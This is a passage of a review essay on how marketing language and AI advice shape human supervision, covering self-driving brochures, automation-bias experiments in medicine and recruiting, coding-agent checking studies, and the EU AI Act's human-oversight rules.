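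The AutonoDrive booklet called the system "self-driving". *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents broad agreement among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that the term correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. By that standard, the booklet made a false claim about the car, even though it also told people to pay attention.

A smaller problem is that an explicit rule might explain some of the difference in answers about handheld calls. In the matching passages that Singer and Jenness print, only the DriveAssist version tells drivers not to use a handheld device. The question about eating is a better comparison, and the gap there was at least as large.

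The experiment also had no group with a neutral description. Researchers noticed that many people arrived expecting the car to do more than it could. The cautious materials may have corrected that belief while the upbeat ones left it unchanged. If so, the results are better evidence that warnings help than that sales pitches do harm. A company choosing between the two brochures would still have reason to use the cautious one.

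The AutonoDrive group overestimated the car more often than the DriveAssist group, even though more of its members recognized that the name was exaggerated. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

### From an introduction to a crash

In a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), 40 participants read an introduction designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car, then spent 17 minutes on a simulated highway. Between events, they had a task unrelated to driving. The researchers tracked how much participants looked at that task and how much they looked at the road and instruments.

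People with the trust-raising introduction looked at the road less and at the task more. When both groups had to take over to avoid a collision in one event, these people took an average of 1.15 seconds longer, enough time for a car at 75 mph to cover about 127 feet. They also had about 0.9 seconds less to spare at their closest point to the obstacle. Six of them hit it, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size and the introduction had no effect, all six crashes would fall in one group only about 2% of the time.

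In two other events, drivers could choose whether to take over, but accounts of what they did conflict. According to the experiment's abstract, the trust-raising group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car, while Singer and Jenness describe that group as less likely to intervene. Their version fits the other results better, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on the optional takeovers.

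The crash result is the strongest evidence that words alone can affect safety, but it applies only partly to Level 2. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, so one who reads that the car is trustworthy and then turns to another task is using it as its designers intended. Level 2 drivers must watch the road throughout, and some cars sound an alert when they look away, so the same message might well affect their gaze less. But a Level 2 driver who does look away is in more danger, because the car may make a mistake without warning.

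The introductions were also about trust. None was neutral, so the experiment can't show whether praise made people worse or caution made them better.

### Whether driving corrects the description

A misleading description would matter less if a few drives corrected the beliefs it created. In a 2013 experiment that Singer and Jenness describe, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, another left out problems, and the third added problems that did not exist. The participants then drove a simulator three times over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system differed widely at first but became more accurate.

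Trust generally rose with practice among people who had read the accurate account or the overly negative one. Among those whose account left out the problems, trust fell with each drive and ended lower than in either of the other groups. Overselling a system may therefore lead customers to trust it too little.

In the AutonoDrive experiment, by contrast, people in both groups tended to become more confident after driving, including about things the car could not do. The share who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62% in the DriveAssist group and from 56% to 67% in the AutonoDrive group. The gap almost closed because the DriveAssist group became nearly as overconfident as the AutonoDrive group.

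The groups' answers to the collision questions also converged, differing on all eight before the drive and on three afterward. The DriveAssist group had become significantly more confident on five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group had not changed significantly on any. The groups still differed in their willingness to eat or make phone calls. A press release by AAA (2020) lists the answers from before the drive as if people had given them afterward, which obscures this pattern.

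Singer and Jenness sensibly suggest that the conflict arose because their drivers rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong. Half an hour on a quiet highway in dry daylight doesn't show people how the system handles a car swerving in from the next lane, and they may have relied on a good general impression instead. In a later road study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust settled after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours, and they tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never experienced. Experience can therefore correct a false claim about a common fault, but it can also lead drivers to forget a true warning about a fault they rarely meet.

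A newer simulator experiment partly supports this. In *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024), 45 people drove a car that combined Level 2 and Level 3 functions. Some received all the information about the limitations they would meet in the next 30 minutes, and the others received a third of it. The less informed group understood the system as well after the drive as the fully informed group had before it. Full information led people to rely on the system more appropriately but did not change how quickly or how well they took over.

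Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, report that most of the AutonoDrive differences persisted after driving. That paper is a journal version of the same experiment with the same 90 drivers, so it is not a replication.

Real buyers may start with worse information than either group had. Singer and Jenness mention a study in which researchers posed as customers at car dealerships around Boston and found that many salespeople described safety-critical systems inadequately or incorrectly. A driver who starts with a false belief about a rare event could keep it for years.

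### Names that tell drivers what to do

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested whether plainer language helps. Thirty-seven employees of Germany's federal highway research institute, none from its automotive engineering division, watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names and, for most systems, a short reminder of the driver's job. For example, this group saw a Level 2 system called "Assisted Mode", followed by "Please supervise and correct", while the other group saw the same system called "Premium Cruise" with no reminder.

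People who saw the plain version correctly identified their role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the marketing-style version (*p* < 0.001). The advantage seemed especially large for hands-free Level 2 driving, where people can easily assume that they don't need to pay attention because they don't need to use their hands. Six of 19 people in the plain group could put all the names in order of automation, and nobody in the marketing-style group could.

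Czupi and Shi asked participants which activities, such as watching a movie or taking a nap, each system allowed. The plain group answered 53% of these questions correctly and the other group 44%, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.186). People can know that they are "the driver" and still be unsure which activities are allowed.

The names and reminders changed together, and more than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had used them to answer, so the names may have had very little effect. Everyone had also read an explanation of the different user roles beforehand, which few car buyers would do. There was no sign that honesty made the product unattractive. The two sets of displays did not differ significantly in how desirable people found them, although a sample of 37 could easily miss a modest loss of appeal.

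Most research on names still examines how people understand them. Ipsos' *What does it mean* (2025), published by the UK government, covers what the public thinks Autopilot, Co-pilot and Full Self-Driving can do, and who it thinks is legally responsible when such features are on. These questions are useful for a regulator, but people can answer them without supervising a system.

### Labels for AI systems

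Researchers can use the same method to study software that gives advice or makes decisions, by describing one program in several ways. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found that the term used for a decision-making system affects how people perceive and evaluate it. They warn that companies could therefore choose terms strategically. Two experiments on how people supervise a machine may also disagree partly because one called it "AI" and the other called it "a computer program".

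How people evaluate a system differs from how they check its work. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) had participants read short stories about a car that plans a route, parks itself or steers around an obstacle. In one version the AI is "trustworthy" and the reader trusts it, while in the other it is "reliable" and the reader relies on it. In each story the reader has already accepted the AI's suggestion. The parking story ends with the car in a tight space and the steering story with the car avoiding the obstacle, so participants have no mistake to catch. The experiment can reveal a change in attitudes, but that change might not affect how a person responds to a wrong answer.

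### Did people miss more errors?

Körber and colleagues came closest to showing that a description makes people miss errors, since they counted crashes. But their experiment, like the AutonoDrive one, tested how well drivers responded to a handover, which the AutonoDrive car signaled with a beep and a flashing red light. Neither experiment measured whether people notice an error that the system doesn't signal, such as a slow drift out of the lane. Radiologists and programmers usually face this kind of error, such as an unmarked tumor or a silent defect in code, and a Level 2 driver can face one at any time.

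In an experiment described by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and had to work out from the dashboard what its Level 2 system was doing. Half first received a short introduction to the icons, which helped many of them recognize when lane-centering had stopped. But most volunteers in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range, a situation in which a driver needs to be ready to brake. The volunteers were not driving, though, and the experiment varied instruction rather than marketing.

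The evidence on convenience is even weaker, because Singer and Jenness promised less work and more capability together. Some of their less prominent results suggest that the capability claims mattered more. They presented AutonoDrive as taking the stress out of driving, but people who read about it did not expect significantly less stress (*p* = 0.129), more comfort (*p* = 0.102) or more fun (*p* = 0.482) than people who read about DriveAssist. The two groups differed far more clearly in their beliefs about avoiding collisions.

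This is only weak evidence. Both groups knew they were about to try hands-free driving, so both may already have expected it to be easy. Either message could also make drivers more willing to eat or make a call. One driver might pick up a sandwich because she thinks the car will avoid a crash, and another because having her hands free seems to be the point of the product.

Researchers could separate the effects of promising capability and promising ease by comparing four groups. All four would use the same system and receive the same account of its limits. One group would also read that the system is highly capable, one that it makes the job effortless, one both claims, and one neither. Everyone would then face the same planted error, with no alarm to warn them. If the promise of ease lowered the share who caught the error from 80% to 65%, the experiment would need about 276 people to have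 an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly three times as many as took part in the Cadillac experiment. Asking participants beforehand what they thought the system could do would show whether the promise of ease worked by changing their beliefs or by making them less willing to interrupt a pleasant drive.

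## Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

Experiments on AI advice test whether people notice a mistake that the machine doesn't signal, which the driving experiments did not test. Researchers collect cases with known answers, such as scans from patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed. Participants see an AI's suggestion as they judge each case, and some suggestions are wrong, often because the researchers planted errors. In the best designs, people also judge the same cases without AI.

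Comparing assisted with unaided work matters because people make many mistakes alone. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. Most of these shared errors aren't clear evidence of blind trust, because in 81 of the 93 the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect with AI.

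### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose which applicants for a software job to interview. Each recruiter judged 44 applications on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The other three had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and Dell'Acqua told each group how accurate its AI was. The results come from the last 32 applications, after a practice period.

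| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Made the correct decision | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

The paper is best known for claiming that recruiters did worse with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second score that also counted how confident recruiters were, the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

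The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder, rather than the better AI making them less attentive.

Recruiters also overrode the 85%-accurate AI in 26% of decisions, although it was wrong in only about 15%, so many of their overrides must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the company would have done better to remove the recruiters, since the AI alone would have scored 85%.

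### Radiologists and a trusted second opinion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. All of the first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

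| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are some of the largest effects in the field. But the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without advice.

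Another mammography study tracked readers' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detect) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. This is unusually direct evidence that people who monitor less miss more errors, although the misses may have caused some of the shorter looks, since a radiologist who sees nothing suspicious has no reason to keep looking.

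### Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in 2025 with 44 physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians had access to correct recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

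The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, these physicians were right in about 62% of those cases. This trial also had no unaided group, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians would have done better without a chatbot.

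A larger experiment did include unaided decisions and had more encouraging results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their AI had outperformed the original doctors across the records of 6,928 patients, but its advice on these hard cases was often poor, so the researchers didn't need to plant errors.

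Working alone, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the AI, they did so 56.3% of the time, although the improvement was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Many physicians seem to have used bad advice as a starting point and then chosen a similar but better treatment. One wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient."

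The share of physicians choosing exactly the treatment the AI recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Sivaraman and colleagues also gave other physicians a list of treatments to avoid, which should have left more room for independent judgment. That group chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than the group given a single recommendation.

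### Taking a chatbot's answer without reasoning

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

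Their first experiment had 359 participants. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that randomly gave the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers.

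That 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong, and many participants would have chosen the tempting answer without it. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

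In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. So at least some surrender is a choice people can reverse, as the effort-saving theory predicts. But the people with rewards and feedback still solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Because the rewards and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

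Puzzles are very different from professional work, so experiments with programmers are a closer test of how people review an AI's output on the job.

### How much expertise protects people

Experience reduced the harm among the radiologists but did not remove it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 28 trained pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Their performance improved overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

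Researchers often measure reliance on numerical advice as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Equal weight, or 0.5, would mean that a pathologist who first estimates 40% and then sees an AI estimate of 60% settles on 50%. This isn't necessarily careless, because averaging the two estimates is reasonable if the AI is about as good as the expert and makes different mistakes. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth.

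Reviewers who act more independently of an AI benefit less from it when it is right. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters gained 11 percentage points from the perfect AI, while the less experienced ones gained 17, apparently because the experienced ones overrode it more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with US military cadets at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

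### Better and more fluent advice

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds that people give an AI's advice more weight the more accurate they believe it is. Shaw and Nave's participants were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more. Some of this added reliance is sensible, because better advice deserves more weight. It becomes a problem if people can no longer recognize the remaining errors, and the recruiters' results are too close to show that this happened.

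Fluency is a separate worry, since a chatbot can defend a wrong answer in confident, well-organized prose. The studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* had not directly tested whether this makes automation bias worse. The closest evidence comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model:

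| Output | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% with the first |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

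The step-by-step explanations were about three times as long as the plain diagnoses, but radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about equally often in both formats. Longer explanations therefore don't necessarily make experts more likely to accept errors, perhaps because they give experts something to check. The apparent advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain, because the model was also right more often in that format. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the outputs were all right or all wrong across formats.

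The timing of AI advice may matter as much as its fluency. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. The effect was especially strong among physicians when a language model's explanation came first. Some designs, such as cognitive forcing, try to prevent this by making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

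### Missing more of the machine's errors but making fewer overall

A reviewer can become worse at catching an AI's mistakes and still make fewer mistakes in total. Suppose a doctor working alone misreads 20% of 1,000 scans, and an AI misreads 100 of the same scans. With the AI's help, the doctor misreads 5% of the 900 scans the AI gets right and 60% of the 100 it gets wrong, for a total of 105 mistakes instead of 200.

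| | Errors on the 900 scans the AI gets right | Errors on the 100 scans the AI gets wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Doctor with AI | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| AI alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The doctor makes three times as many errors on the scans the AI misreads, which is severe automation bias, but patients receive about half as many wrong readings overall. An experiment that reported only the middle column would make a useful product look dangerous.

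The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong and which errors do the most harm. If the doctor kept the same habits but the AI erred on more than about 27% of scans, the doctor would do better alone. The doctor would also do more harm with the AI than without it if a mistake on a scan the AI misreads were five times as harmful as any other, for instance because those scans included the rare cancers.

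Help from AI often improves results. In the lung pathology trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with AI, and accuracy fell in only 0.6% of readings. Even Shaw and Nave's unreliable chatbot may have helped overall, since its users solved an average of about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes evidence that clinicians using a language model outperform unaided clinicians on average on several measures of diagnosis, although the size of the benefit varies and positive results may be more likely to be published. In one randomized trial it describes, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

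In the last row of the table, the doctor makes five more errors than the AI would make alone. Real trials have had similar results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither did better than the AI alone. When that happens, a company can truthfully advertise that its product helps doctors, even though the doctors' review does little to make the product safer.

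### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms used by governments, for example in criminal justice and welfare. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can justify an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when the algorithm fails. Green proposes instead that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works.

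The experiments support part of this argument. Recruiters, radiologists and physicians were free to reject bad advice but often didn't. In the sepsis experiment, however, the physicians did far better than the system's recommendations, which shows that people can sometimes correct a weak system. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the task and the reviewers, which is a good reason to demand evidence first, as Green proposes. None of these experiments tests his claim about legitimacy, which concerns how institutions behave.

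Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Unusually for a law, it names automation bias. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

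EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these rules. The rules for uses such as hiring will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Its physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question it, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't rule out that the training helped somewhat. But the result fits the older finding that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

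For most systems, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and a company could probably meet much of the awareness requirement with a warning and a training course. The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, is more concrete. In most cases, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this guarantees little if the system first shows both reviewers the same high-confidence suggestion.

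### Short sessions and frequent errors

Most of these experiments used AI that was wrong far more often than a company would want in a product.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Lung pathology trial | 2% |
| Dell’Acqua, imperfect AIs | 15% or 25% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20–35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the first 10 scans | 30% |
| Physicians in Pakistan, group with planted errors | 50% |
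| Shaw and Nave | About 50% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, single recommendation | 68% (not optimal) |

Researchers have a good reason to include so many AI errors, because an experiment with 1 error in 200 cases would need an enormous number of cases. But the frequent errors make AI assistance look worse overall than it would be at work. They could also make reviewers look better at catching errors than they really are, because people who have just seen the AI make a mistake have a reason to stay alert, and bad advice is easier to spot when people see it often.

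The sessions were short as well. The sepsis physicians took a median of 18 minutes, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour. Participants didn't have time to develop the habits of someone who has approved an AI's work every day for a year, or to lose the skill needed to correct it. People at work can also do things that participants couldn't, for example consult colleagues or examine a patient.

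We can learn even less about marketing from the experiments, because researchers seldom vary how they describe the AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues did vary the label, giving clinicians advice written by people and presenting some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate regardless of its label.

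Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closer to testing framing, although he did not intend it to. His instructions described the 85% accurate AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% accurate AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". In eight practice applications, the better AI would make an average of 1.2 mistakes and the weaker one 2, so recruiters had little experience to go on and may have relied mostly on the description. Collins suggests giving the better AI the more modest description to see whether the wording caused the difference in effort. If recruiters then spent 30 seconds on each application instead of 19, a company could get more careful checking by changing only how it describes the AI.

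Both descriptions were about accuracy, not about making the job easier. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters afterward whether they had enjoyed the task, but his published results don't relate their answers to how carefully they checked.

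## Experiments on programmers using coding assistants

Programmers can run a piece of code immediately and see what it does, whereas radiologists may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Many teams also use automatic tests, which feed sample inputs to the code and compare its output with the correct answers. But tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, so code can pass all of them and still contain a silent defect.

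### From single lines to finished tasks

Early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. The programmer read each suggestion and accepted, changed or rejected it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying Copilot's suggestions.

Given a goal, a coding agent plans the changes, edits the files, runs tests and tries again if they fail, and the programmer may look only at the result. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that he had to go back and forth with older tools, but with an agent "you ask it one shot and it does it." Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and participants described moving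 from writing code to supervising it. The survey figures show a shift in the balance between creating and verifying code, but not an increase in reviewing.

With agents, programmers had actions to approve as well as code to review. A command can delete data and a file can contain passwords, and these problems may not show up in the code.

Developers who review generated code carefully may not be as careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't make them cautious, although heavy users may both hear about more incidents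 and approve more actions.

### An early experiment on security

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and 14 worked without one. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When the task was to add a record to a database, 36% of them wrote code that would let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a text field, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant were more confident on average that their code was secure.

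The experiment was small, and after Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and training, the overall difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Codex was also much weaker than current agents, so the results are poor evidence of how secure AI-written code is today. But experiments with later tools have found the same mismatch between confidence and quality.

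### Checking a summary instead of the code

Some researchers hope that programmers can check AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code an AI writes. Assertions are short statements in code of what must be true of a program's result. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can judge them correctly. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each, some correct and some not. One assertion was for a function that lists the items two lists share, without repeats. The faulty version looked plausible, but it would reject a correct answer if the first list contained the same number twice.

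The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but were inclined to accept what they saw. They were about equally confident when judging correct and incorrect assertions.

Those rates would cause a different problem at work, where errors are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 assertions were wrong, a programmer who judged them at the same rates would catch about 25 of them and reject about 247 correct ones, so only 9% of the programmer's objections would be justified. Most people would soon learn to object less often, and would then miss more real errors.

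Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Low-quality explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and they made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped when checking them was much easier than doing the task. Here, a programmer had to compare the explanation with the assertion and the assertion with the function, so the explanation may not have saved any effort.

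*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's mental workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to people still having to understand the code themselves while also comparing the AI's account with their own.

### Code that passes its tests

The 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed often judged an agent's work by whether it appeared to run. They could spend a long time with an agent without examining anything, for instance by repeatedly telling it to fix something that was broken. A visible mistake could change that. One interviewee said that catching an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it."

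The researchers then ran an experiment to see how people check an agent's work when nothing looks wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks for which they had to use a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in the other two.

Participants could submit their work only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Correct code and silently defective code both passed, while code with a visible failure was rejected with a comment explaining what was wrong.

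The silent defects were the kind of mistake that causes trouble in ordinary software. In a billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged back-to-back classes as though they overlapped. Anyone could expose the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. One participant never started their last silent-defect task. The table shows how far participants got.

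| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example, and missed the defect | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did more than the required checks, but in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested anything specific to the task. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which feels like verification but relies on the agent that made the mistake. Telling people to check more may therefore do little good unless they also know what to look for.

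Other research suggests that people who delegate often still check the work. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 participants had an AI write their code, and 11 of them spent the checking stage reading the code to see whether it was good and followed the approach they had in mind.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rarely knew when they had missed a defect, so their confidence was almost no help in judging whether their code was ready. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six tasks, although the share who caught the defect ranged from 8% on the timetable task to 75% on billing.

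Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Hindsight may explain part of this difference, because finding a defect is good evidence that you checked properly.

People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent fixing the code, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. More time wasn't enough on its own, since people spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and 6.1 on the billing task, but only one person in 12 caught the timetable defect.

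Careful checking was also hard to observe from outside. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably predict who would succeed. An employer who judged reviewers by their activity might well reward the less careful ones.

Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed complicated jobs to an AI agent were not detectably better at noticing its mistakes, which suggests that using agents may not be enough to teach people to supervise them.

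After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the required checks, but they were better at recognizing a defect when they had evidence of one. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the feedback rather than practice. Some participants also became suspicious. One who had failed a task thought there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Such suspicion would be less likely in an ordinary job.

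The experiment's conditions could have made participants either more or less careful than usual. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, far more than most users would tolerate, which should have kept people alert. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks "felt low stakes." The experiment also had no group that worked without an agent. Someone who wrote the billing code by hand might also have forgotten about refunds, so the experiment shows that people missed the agent's mistakes but not that they would have written better code alone.

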